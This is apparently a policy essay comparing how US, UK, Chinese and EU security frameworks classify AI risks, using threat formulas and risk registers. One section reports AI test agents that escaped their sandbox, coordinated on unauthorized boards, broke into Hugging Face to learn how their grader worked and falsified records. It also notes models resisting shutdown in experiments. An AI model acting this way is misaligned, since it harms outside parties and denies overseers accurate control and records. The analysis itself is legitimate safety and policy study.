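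According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), AI is far more prominent in the new US threat assessment than in the 2024 or 2025 editions, mostly as something that changes the threats from China, Russia and terrorist groups rather than as a separate threat. But neither the assessment nor the hearing included meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation and election interference. The heads of the CIA and of national intelligence had both raised AI-made propaganda at the equivalent hearing two years earlier. Defense One notes that such propaganda has since proliferated, while Trump's administration and party have dismantled American efforts against misinformation.

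AI disinformation dropped off the list even though it passes every narrow test for a security threat, since it involves a hostile actor, often a foreign state, with the intent and ability to do harm. In this case, the domestic politics of free speech seems to have mattered more than a strict rule about enemies and intent, which sceptics of wide definitions sometimes treat as enough to settle what belongs on the list.

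People who are used to thinking about rival states readily attribute an attack to one, even when the official source does not. Gabbard's one concrete example of AI in a cyberattack was an extortion operation in August 2025 against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. She attributed it to "cyber actors". Defense One's report calls the operation "China-run", a description that does not appear in her statement.

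### The British strategy of 2025

The UK Government published its *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025), subtitled "Security for the British People in a Dangerous World", on 24 June 2025. In the foreword, the prime minister named Russian aggression, strategic competition, extremist ideologies and hostile state activity on British soil. He also listed technology, as something that is transforming both war and domestic security and so changes how the other dangers work. Lynch (2025) reported the government's warning that the country must prepare for a "wartime scenario" at home for the first time in many years.

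ADS's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) lists the strategy's three pillars as security at home, strength abroad and sovereign capabilities. ADS is a trade body whose members would supply many of those capabilities. AI fits most easily under the third pillar. Lynch mentions plans to invest more in AI, and the government told Parliament that it wanted "to embed national security in our artificial intelligence agenda", according to the statement in Westminster Brief's *National Security Strategy*. That phrase is broad enough that a minister could use it to justify testing models for signs that they evade control, or keeping a Chinese supplier out of a data centre.

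techUK's *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments* (2025) explains that the strategy is meant to last for the whole parliament and brings together many separate pieces of work, including reviews of defence, China, resilience and AI. As a result, a hazard that gets little attention in the main strategy may still have a place in one of the documents around it. Loss of control, for example, is in the technology department's AI register. An American official would have had more trouble finding such a place in 2025, so silence in a British strategy probably matters less.

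### China's definition

The Chinese government has written a general definition of national security into law, which American and British governments have mostly avoided doing. Article 2 of the 2015 National Security Law defines it as a condition in which the state's political power, sovereignty, unity and territory, the welfare of the people, sustainable economic and social development, and other major interests are relatively free from danger and from internal and external threats. The definition also includes the ability to maintain that condition.

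China's national security law refers to danger as well as threats, so a risk can count even if nobody intends harm. In that respect the law is close to Baldwin's definition, but it specifies which values to protect. It puts political power first, which in China means the rule of the Communist Party.

The law is based on China's "holistic" concept of national security, which Xi Jinping introduced in 2014. It originally covered eleven fields, including political, military, economic, cultural, ecological and nuclear security. Officials have since added more, including AI. Xi made political security the foundation of all the others.

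Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and a critic of Beijing, told a committee of the US Congress that the Chinese Communist Party's security strategy reflects "expansive threat perceptions" that require the party to extend its power beyond China's borders (Hoffman 2023, *Written testimony for the record*). She quotes Xi's report to the 2022 party congress, in which he listed AI, biotechnology and new materials among the "new growth engines" of the economy. She also warns that Americans overlook weaknesses in their supply chains because they judge risk by their own idea of national security rather than China's.

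In May 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a white paper on national security that restated the holistic concept. AI takes up little of the paper and appears mainly as one of several emerging fields that bring new risks. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 was more specific, calling for AI to remain under human control at all times and for governments to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing it. On paper, China's government accepts at least three of the four cases as security matters, and its definition of national security is broad enough to include the fourth.

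Hoffman describes police guidelines for facial recognition that include the ability to detect Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Such surveillance makes the state more secure by the first item in the government's own definition of security. Gradual displacement would count as both a loss and a gain in this framework. People who lose their influence over the state are worse off, which counts against "the welfare of the people", but they are also less able to challenge the party, which counts as a gain for political security.

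### A framework that starts from the damage

In the Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief started instead with the services that have to keep working in any crisis, such as hospitals, electricity, water and transport. They then considered what could interrupt those services, including floods, pandemics, industrial accidents, sabotage and war. Officials call this an all-hazards approach. The strategy's best-known recommendation is that households should be able to manage for 72 hours without help.

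A hospital manager preparing for three days without power does not need to know whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI agent caused the outage. The pathogen case therefore passes, and so does the unauthorized agent case if the disruption is large enough, without anyone having to decide whether software can be an enemy.

Preparedness works less well for the other two cases, permanent loss of control and gradual displacement. It assumes that the crisis will end and that people can then repair the damage. A permanent loss of control would not end, so storing three days of bottled water would do little to help. In the gradual displacement case, hospitals and power stations would keep running, perhaps better than before, so there would be no disruption to prepare for.

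The EU strategy does not treat AI itself as a separate danger, and EU officials often describe it as a weapon that someone uses. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said in March 2026 that "AI has taken cognitive warfare to the next level", according to Defense One. The next day, the American agencies released an assessment that barely touched on the subject. The EU handles the risks of the technology itself mainly through its AI Act, an ordinary regulation.

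The table compares the documents by the same three tests. "Usually" means that most of the dangers a document lists come from a hostile actor.

| Document | What it protects | Is intent required? | Main role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US strategy, 2022 | The American people, prosperity, democratic values | No | Field of rivalry |
| US strategy, 2025 | Sovereignty, borders, economy, way of life | Usually | Lead to keep |
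| US threat assessment, 2026 | US citizens, territory and interests | Usually | Rival's advantage and tool of war, with brief warnings about control |
| UK strategy, 2025 | The British people | Usually | Capability to build |
| Chinese law of 2015 and white paper of 2025 | Party rule, territory, public welfare, development | No | One of several new fields of risk |
| EU preparedness strategy, 2025 | Services that society depends on | No | Attacker's tool |

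### From AI safety to AI security in London

A government can also change which risks it treats as security threats by changing an institution's purpose. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or abuse children. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

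In each of Kyle's examples, including the pathogen case, a person is responsible for the harm. The institute also went on studying whether models might escape human oversight, although someone who read only the announcement might have concluded that Britain had given up on that risk. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research into making advanced AI systems behave as people intend.

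The new name changed how the institute justified its work on extreme risks more than it changed the work itself. It probably made the institute easier to defend to ministers who were raising defence spending and to an American government that disliked the word "safety". In June 2025, the US renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People worried about harm from everyday uses of AI, such as an automated system that treats some applicants unfairly, lost out because they now had to take their concerns elsewhere.

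### The Super Intelligence Force

US institutions have changed without a revision of the national strategy, which treats AI only as an advantage. Less than a year after publishing it, Trump signed an accord with technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal safety teams and outside auditors, which make sense only if the AI systems themselves might do something dangerous. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that broke its promises would mainly risk embarrassment.

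The Super Intelligence Force came a few days later, led by Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence. According to Frudd in The Epoch Times, at its first meeting in mid-October the group outlined a plan for carrying out the accord, set up committees, arranged for the Department of Labor to report regularly on AI's effects on the workforce and the economy, and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a study of risks. This is apparently the 120-day study that Stan describes, which would be due around mid-February 2027 if the 120 days began at that meeting.

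The study's headings cover more of the four cases than Trump's strategy does. Biosecurity covers the pathogen case, and "model control and accountability" could include both the unauthorized agent and loss of control. The labour reports cover a small part of gradual displacement. Their figures on jobs and wages would show whether employers still need people, but not whether governments still listen to them, which is Kulveit and colleagues' main worry.

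However, the day after the meeting, Clayton talked mostly about rivals. He told CNBC that the Chinese, Russians, Iranians and North Koreans all have significant technical ability and that "we need to stay ahead of them", Frudd reports. He also spoke about spies and about protecting water, electricity and defence networks from attackers who use AI. His remarks are consistent with the study, but they suggest which of its headings will get the most attention.

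The group's name does not settle the matter either, since a body called the Super Intelligence Force could easily spend all its time on ordinary hacking. "Superintelligence" originally meant a system far more intelligent than any human, and people who feared losing control of such a system did much to popularize the word. Trump now uses it for AI in general. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) contrasts this use with the original meaning.

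### Is slowing down the danger?

Trump leaves AI hazards off the list and argues that measures against them threaten national security. His argument assumes that the leading country in AI will dominate the others and that regulation slows American companies but not Chinese ones, so regulation would help China win. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote on 21 September 2026. He then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026) quotes both statements and was written by a scholar of technology and international relations who disagrees with him.

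Clayton made a similar case after police arrested a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI. The engineer had allegedly hidden a recording device in an office where staff held confidential meetings. Clayton said the incident showed why winning the race is "a national security prerogative".

The scholar accepts that a Chinese lead in AI would be an alarming setback, but argues that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, and that an unregulated industry is now a greater danger to Americans than a surge in Chinese abilities. The scholar points to recent cases of AI "going rogue" and to terrorists and hostile states that could use better models to build weapons.

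The effect of an American slowdown depends on how Chinese developers make progress. If they learn a lot from American models, whether by stealing secrets or by studying what companies release, a slowdown gives them less to copy. If they would make the same progress by themselves, it mostly gives them time to catch up. Clayton's warnings about spies fit the first possibility, which may weaken his own argument, since a country whose secrets leak is doing research for its rivals. But the warnings don't prove that Chinese progress depends on American work, because theft may save a rival a few months without being the main reason for its progress. A rival only a few months behind could overtake a leader that stops.

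An American lead in AI also doesn't stop hostile states from using American models. Frudd cites a report by Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, which found that the Iranian regime had used its models to track and target US Navy ships in the Middle East. An operation linked to China had used them to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and to try to recruit them as spies. A lead is still useful for defence, as Clayton says, because engineers can use the same models to find and repair weak points before attackers find them.

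The race argument is weaker for loss of control, because a country that wins a race to build a system it cannot control has not protected itself or anyone else. Gabbard's prepared remarks for the Senate came close to this point. According to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she was to say that "even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", the wide adoption of AI "poses risks". The wording is strange, but it separates the risks of the technology from the question of who leads. In the hearing, she left out the words about China overtaking the U.S. and called the risks "serious".

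The Trump administration has since conceded in practice that China is not the only danger, by asking American companies to guard against failures of their own systems. But it has not accepted that anyone should slow down because of the risk of such failures.

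## Who or what can be a threat: states, groups, accidents and AI systems

Most of the dangers in Trump's 2025 strategy come from someone with hostile plans. Security officials have long thought about threats this way, and during the Cold War a political scientist expressed the idea as a formula. The formula works well for armies but badly for accidents, because accidents involve no hostile intent.

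### Capability times intent

J. David Singer (1958), in *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*, proposed that the threat a government perceives from a rival depends on two estimates:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Multiplying estimates of capability and intent works well for assessing rival states. The US government worries much more about North Korea's nuclear weapons than about Britain's, although Britain has more of them, because it estimates Britain's intent to attack at roughly zero. Adding the two estimates instead could make Britain look like the more dangerous country.

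Capability and intent are both estimates, and intent is harder to estimate because decisions, unlike missile sites, can't be photographed. Singer pointed out that each side in an arms race tends to treat the other's weapons as evidence of its plans, so both may arm against a hostile intent that neither had at first.

American agencies later took up a longer formula, which covers the risk and not only the enemy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes it as a typical framing in US intelligence and homeland security work:

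risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the longer formula, threat still means an actor's intent and capability, vulnerability means the weaknesses that would let the actor succeed, and consequence means the harm that would follow. Officials can choose which term to work on. During the Cold War, neither superpower could do much about the other's intentions, but they could install hotlines, which made war through misunderstanding less likely, and sign treaties that limited their arsenals.

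### When intent is zero

Suppose a failure at a water treatment works would cost a city £200 million, and a hostile group scores 0.5 for intent and 0.1 for capability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying these scores gives a threat of 0.05, which can be treated as a 5% chance of an attack in any year. If one attack in five would succeed, the vulnerability is 0.2, and the risk is 0.05 × 0.2 × £200 million, or £2 million a year.

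Now suppose the danger is a fault in the software that adds chlorine to the water. The software's capability is 1 because it already runs the pumps, but its intent is 0, so the threat is 1 × 0 = 0. The risk is then 0 × 0.2 × £200 million = 0, and it would still be 0 if the damage were £200 billion.

Few officials would accept that something without intent cannot be a threat. The Federation of American Scientists doesn't accept it for polio, which it says once posed a high threat. But it also defines threat as intent times capability, and a virus has no intent. Taken literally, its formulas for threat and risk give polio a risk of zero, even in years when the disease paralysed hundreds of thousands of children. The example makes sense only if "threat" means something else here, such as how widely the virus was spreading.

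The repair is to write that other meaning into the formula:

risk = probability that the event starts × vulnerability × consequence

If the chlorine software develops a fault one year in ten, and engineers fail to catch one fault in five, the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × £200 million, or £4 million a year. That is twice the risk from the hostile group, which is still £2 million a year because the 0.05 was already the chance of an attack. Officials can now use the same formula to compare saboteurs, floods and viruses.

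Officials also need to know which of these threats can reason and adapt. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the terms in a risk calculation, such as the chance of attack and the target's vulnerability, are not independent, because attackers adapt. Suppose one treatment plant is impossible to break into and another is wide open, so their average vulnerability is 0.5, and the chance of attack averages 10% a year per plant. An official who multiplies these averages expects 0.05 successful attacks a year at each plant, or 0.1 in total. But attackers who know which plant is open will ignore the other, so all 0.2 expected attacks a year will hit the open plant and succeed, twice as many as the official estimated.

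Unlike a software fault, an AI agent might look for the weaker waterworks. It wouldn't need to be hostile to the water company to do this. If one way of completing its task is blocked, it may well try another.

### How small groups joined the list

In *COVID-19 and climate change will change the definition of national security*, Patrick (2020) writes that American foreign policy experts still mostly believed the most serious dangers came from adversaries with enough military power to attack the United States or frustrate its aims. After the attacks of September 2001, they had added terrorists to a list that previously consisted of rival powers and rogue states.

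President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 explained the change as Singer might have, in terms of intent and capability. Groups with extreme aims had existed for a long time, but officials had assumed that they lacked the means to do great damage. The strategy warned of "catastrophic technologies in the hands of the embittered few". It argued that deterrence would not work against people who wanted to die and had no territory to lose, so the United States might have to strike before a threat had fully formed. The following year Bush invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have, which showed that estimates of capability can be wrong too.

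The UN Security Council took a less warlike approach in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004. The resolution forbids states from helping non-state actors acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to outlaw such attempts and to control the relevant materials in laboratories and at borders. The council assumed that someone would want these weapons and tried to keep the capability out of reach, without naming any group or estimating its intent.

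The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity" not acting under the lawful authority of any state. The small group in the pathogen case clearly qualifies. An AI agent could perhaps count as an "entity", but the diplomats who wrote the resolution in 2004 were not thinking of software, and the laws they asked for are of little use against something a court cannot try.

### How much AI helps a novice

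In the pathogen case the intent is given, so the threat depends on capability. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan writes that AI tools can help unsophisticated groups develop biological or chemical weapons "at an expert level", from finding materials to making the weapon. He calls this help "malicious uplift". His essay comes from a dialogue between American and Chinese specialists run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University.

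The best public test of the claim, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results, though it has serious limits. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, with their safety filters switched off.

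The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus they made was one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. They received training only in safety and the general use of AI models, and had to work out what each task involved and which supplies to ask for. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

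Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 6% of the time. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

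So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the actual results, they calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study's other limits mean that it may overstate or understate what a real group could do. The participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, as a real group would. But they also could not study between sessions, and a determined group would be unlikely to stop after four hours. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show the hand movements. Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the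 worst case.

If the central estimate did apply to a hostile group, that group would be 1.4 times as threatening as before under Singer's formula, or 2.6 times at the top of the range. Such an increase is worth preventing when the consequence is an epidemic, but it is far too small to turn beginners into experts. Chan's claim may become true of later models, but nobody had shown it for the models of mid-2025.

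In a useful correction to Chan, Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, argues that AI tools for biological design become most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, easy access to materials across borders, and practical know-how spreading online. Much of this counts as vulnerability in the longer formula, and governments can reduce it without knowing who the enemy is. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings favours screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA. He also warns that biology is harder to police than nuclear technology because laboratories and computers don't need large, distinctive buildings that inspectors can find.

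Chan's proposals include common safety rules for American and Chinese models, so that a malicious group cannot pick the laxer country's product. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up a hotline in case a group attacks one country and makes it look like the work of the other. The hotline proposal reflects how hard it is to tell states and small groups apart in practice, since criminals can pose as a government or work for one that denies hiring them.

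### Threats with no actor

Terrorists fit Singer's formula because they have intentions. In *An Age of Actorless Threats*, an essay published on the website Just Security in October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic and wildfires, Hendrix and Bazilian (2020) argued that the United States also had to address threats with no actor behind them. The pandemic had already killed over 200,000 Americans. They wrote that if North Korea or the Islamic State had done that, the government would have had a strategy to punish the attack and deter the next one, but that nuclear weapons and special forces were no use against a virus.

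Hendrix and Bazilian wanted the military and intelligence services to give pandemics and climate change clear priority and to change their training and budgets accordingly. They also wanted agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency to take part in security discussions, which they seldom did. They admitted that there were "real risks" in presenting these problems as primarily security issues, but replied that securitizing a problem is not the same as militarizing it. They used "securitize" more loosely than Buzan and Wæver, for whom securitization leads to exceptional measures, whereas Hendrix and Bazilian mainly wanted to involve more civilians in security discussions.

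In *Climate Change Must Be Tackled as a Global Security Risk*, Busby, Bazilian and Krampe (2021) used the phrase "actorless threats" for dangers that nobody intends but whose effects are "no less severe" than those of an attack. They noted that the United Nations had asked for modest sums to help Syria through the drought before its civil war. Governments gave a quarter of the amount in 2008 and a third in 2009, and the United States gave nothing. Scholars disagree about how much the drought contributed to the war, but the example shows the kind of underfunding that advocates hoped the label would correct. Hagens, in *The National Security Risks We're Not Prepared For*, later stretched the phrase to cover breakdowns in global supply chains.

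The term "actorless threat" had become broad enough to cover almost anything that goes wrong on a large scale, which is the main objection to it. It is a contradiction under Singer's formula, which multiplies capability by intent, because without an actor there is no intent and the product is zero. The formula may be too narrow, but an official who hears of a threat can usefully ask who is behind it, what they want and whether they can be deterred. These questions have no answers for a virus, which can already be called a "hazard". Deudney had similarly argued about pollution that a problem does not become a job for soldiers just because it kills people. Hendrix and Bazilian's remarks about nuclear weapons and special forces somewhat support his argument.

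Their stronger argument is that if presidents give most of their time and money to whatever their advisers call a threat, an agency that deals only with hazards will struggle to be heard, however accurate that term is. A president could invite the environmental officials without calling their subject a threat, but few had done so.

Some threats called "actorless" do result from people's actions. Billions of people contribute to climate change without intending the harm, whereas a virus has no actor behind it. Gradual displacement by AI is like climate change, because managers, ministers and customers all act deliberately, though none of them may want the result. A government can tax, regulate or persuade them, which it cannot do with a virus.

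### Who attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models when AI agents escaped their isolated environment. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI later said the agents had also entered accounts on four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

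Much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that more than 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the attack grew out of a shared effort to fool the system that scored the agents. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

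The damage was apparently small. Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders, said that nobody had stolen critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish news report. He also said that when his staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety restrictions hindered them, and they had to switch to an open model that they could adapt themselves. Developers build in such restrictions because they can only infer a user's intent from the request. The restrictions can also affect defenders, whose questions about an attack look much like an attacker's.

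One could call the agents the actor. They planned, shared work and persisted, so in the ordinary sense they intended to break in. As far as METR could tell, they did not intend to harm Hugging Face, just as a burglar who wants documents does not intend to harm the homeowner. Singer had no reason to separate intending an act from intending harm, since a general who plans an invasion normally intends both. The agents score high on intent if it means pursuing a goal through somebody else's computers, but zero if it means hostility, in which case the incident was no threat at all.

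Some agents also tried to alter or conceal the records of what they had done. METR found successful small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A court might take such concealment by a person as a sign of guilt, but it is weaker evidence in an agent because hiding a step may be just another way to get a better score.

In a report funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, the Federation of American Scientists describes two views of where the threat from AI comes from. People who see AI as a normal technology attribute the threat to the humans who build and use it. Others expect increasingly autonomous systems to become threat actors themselves. They argue that systems with very different goals may take similar intermediate steps, such as resisting shutdown, because those steps help with almost any goal. Models have behaved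 this way in experiments, but critics say researchers often set up artificial situations that encouraged the behavior.

The Hugging Face incident weakens that reply but does not refute it. The agents broke into a real company that had not agreed to take part, as a step toward a goal unrelated to the company. But they were in a hacking test, so OpenAI had at least asked them to hack something.

OpenAI could also count as a threat. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, accuses it of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests go on, which he called "reckless". Nobody accuses it of wanting to attack Hugging Face. METR did not establish when OpenAI knew. The researchers mostly examined a single week in July, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. A formula based on intent cannot account for recklessness, because a reckless person takes a risk without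 wanting the harm. The repaired formula accounts for it as something that raises the probability that the event starts.

The incident may also have been an accident with no actor behind it. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, predicts accidents in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and react too fast for anyone to step in. More than a thousand agents passing files to one another seem to fit that description, and METR thought that together they had done things they probably could not have done alone. The Federation of American Scientists notes that researchers who study aircraft carriers and nuclear plants are more hopeful. They find that some organizations run dangerous systems safely for years, partly because the people closest to the work can stop it when something looks wrong. If Hawley is right, OpenAI had that chance and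 did not take it, so it may bear some blame for the accident.

### Who took up the case

Each answer suggests that a different part of government should respond. Cyber defence agencies deal with intruders, regulators and courts deal with careless companies, and safety investigators deal with accidents. Much of the public questioning about Hugging Face came from legislators instead.

Hawley opened his investigation as chairman of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, probably using it because he runs it. The subcommittee more often deals with hurricanes. His letter of 9 September asked OpenAI 16 questions and requested answers by 1 October. In it he wrote of "autonomous collusion" by the agents, as if they were conspirators, but he asked Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, for an explanation.

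Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately about reports that the agents had used public websites to coordinate, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Reuters had found coordination messages on a German-language wiki and more than ten other sites. Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they need to judge its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). His request suggests the agencies did not yet have it. OpenAI replied that it had investigated at length and published a detailed report.

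Members of the House of Representatives had already asked for the company's internal incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them a week later. *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes the Senate investigation as a mild concession to public anger, since most bills to regulate AI have not even reached a committee vote. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's scepticism about Congress seems reasonable. Legislators can request documents and write laws, but they cannot stop an agent that is already inside somebody's network. A government that had classed the incident as an attack by a foreign state would not have left the questioning to legislators.

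### Where the other two cases fit

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts six AI risks by whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from humans, AI or both. Chin avoids the usual phrase "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. The table matches Chin's categories to the four cases and adds the result of applying Singer's formula, taking intent to mean hostile intent.

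| Case | Nearest category in Chin | Intent | Source | Capability × intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Intentional | Humans | Above zero |
| Unauthorized agent | Cyber offence | Intentional | Variable | Zero, unless the agent's own goals count as hostile |
| Loss of control | Sudden loss of control | Variable | AI | Anything from zero upward |
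| Gradual displacement | Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Variable | Zero |

The unauthorized agent doesn't fit neatly into Chin's categories of intentional and unintentional harm. He classes cyber offence as intentional, but he also says that AI systems could in theory carry out an attack with no human involvement, and he doesn't say whose intent that would be. The classification matters because he matches remedies to it. For intentional harm he suggests checking customers' identities and catching malicious users, neither of which would have helped in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents were OpenAI's own. His remedies for unintentional harm, clearer accountability and careful study of failures, suit that incident much better.

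In discussing sudden loss of control, Chin argues that an AI system could cause a catastrophe without meaning to, provided it was competent enough to make plans and carry them out. His argument therefore does not depend on whether machines can want anything. His comparison with the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the army overthrew an elected president, is less convincing. He cites it as an example of a system that quickly lost control to a capable opponent, but the generals meant to seize power, so the comparison reintroduces intent. It may also encourage officials to watch for plotters when they should be checking how well the system's controls work.

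Gradual displacement fails Singer's test completely. Chin notes that it is also hard to prevent early on, because it comes from AI doing useful work, which most people want. He compares it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost a trillion dollars from the value of American shares, which recovered within half an hour. The comparison works in that traders had taken years to hand the market over to algorithms. But the crash was sudden and everyone noticed it, whereas people could lose their influence without any crash.

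For the same reason, the repaired formula does not quite work for gradual displacement either. It needs the probability that an event starts, and nobody can say what the starting event would be. An official could set that probability to 1, on the view that the process has already begun. The estimate would then depend entirely on how well institutions can resist the process and how bad the result would be, and nobody has good figures for either.

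## How risk registers score likelihood and impact

British officials estimate the likelihood and harm of about ninety risks, most of which they understand much better than gradual displacement. Their classified assessment is called the National Security Risk Assessment. The government published the latest public version, the National Risk Register, on 14 July 2026, mainly for emergency planners and businesses.

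### How a danger gets its scores

Suppose somebody proposes a new entry based on the unauthorized agent case, in which the agent breaks into hospital computers. The entry would have to go through the same steps as any other.

The Cabinet Office asks experts in government, universities and industry which risks to include. According to its *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk goes to a lead department, normally the one that deals with the subject every day, whose officials score it. The hospital agent could go to the health department, whose patients it would harm, or to the technology department, which follows AI. The choice matters because the lead department also leads the planning for the risk.

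The department then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, they assume a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity for several weeks. For the hospital agent, they might choose an afternoon of disruption at one hospital or a month without patient records nationwide. This choice largely determines both scores, since the month without records would be far worse and far less likely. But the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) gives no figure for how unlikely an extreme must be before officials exclude it.

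When one scenario cannot represent every form of a risk, officials write several. In its 2025 register, the Cabinet Office divided chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks into three sizes. Small attacks scored 2 for impact and medium ones scored 3, and both had a 5–25% chance. Large attacks scored 5 for impact but were less likely.

UK officials score a scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. They combine these scores into an overall score that depends mostly on the worst consequences, according to the government's guide to the 2026 register. They mainly count harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. A pathogen that killed a million people overseas but nobody in Britain could therefore score lower than one that killed 2,000 people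 in Leeds.

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within two years for malicious risks, or within five years for other risks. For accidents and natural hazards, officials rely on past data, models and expert judgement. For malicious risks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, which is close to the American formula that gives a software fault a risk of zero. Neither method suits the hospital agent well, because officials would have to estimate a program's intent if they called it malicious, and would have very few earlier cases to learn from if they called it an accident.

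The table shows the 2025 scales, with deaths and economic cost as two examples of how officials measure impact.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The top likelihood score starts at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are fairly unlikely.

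Panels of outside and government experts, each with an independent chair, then question the department's figures. They look for weak evidence and for impact scores that don't match those of similar risks. Each score also gets a confidence rating that depends partly on the quality of the evidence, so the hospital agent would presumably get a low rating.

Finally, officials place the risk on a matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. They group some of the most sensitive risks and publish only each group's average position. This protects secrets, but an average can hide a serious danger. If a group contained one attack with an impact of 5 and another with an impact of 1, readers would see an impact of 3.

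### The pandemic and AI on the 2026 matrix

The 2026 register contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a 5–25% chance. In the scenario, an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill. Failure of the water supply has the same scores. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), published by BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruption, calls these two the most severe risks Britain faces.

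The 2025 edition gave water failure an impact score of 1, the lowest. Officials raised it to 5 after further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than they had expected. If officials can misjudge the impact of a water failure by four points on a five-point scale, even though engineers have run water systems for well over a century, any score they gave to loss of control over AI would be little more than a guess.

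Defence Online counts seven new risks in the 2026 edition. They include cyberattacks on water companies and data centres, interference in elections, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. Officials removed disruption of Russian gas supplies from the register because Britain now depends on that gas much less.

Neither the additions nor the 2025 edition includes an entry for AI itself. The guide presents AI mainly as something that worsens other risks. In its example, AI automates cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. Departments must also show how long-term problems, including AI, could worsen each emergency they score.

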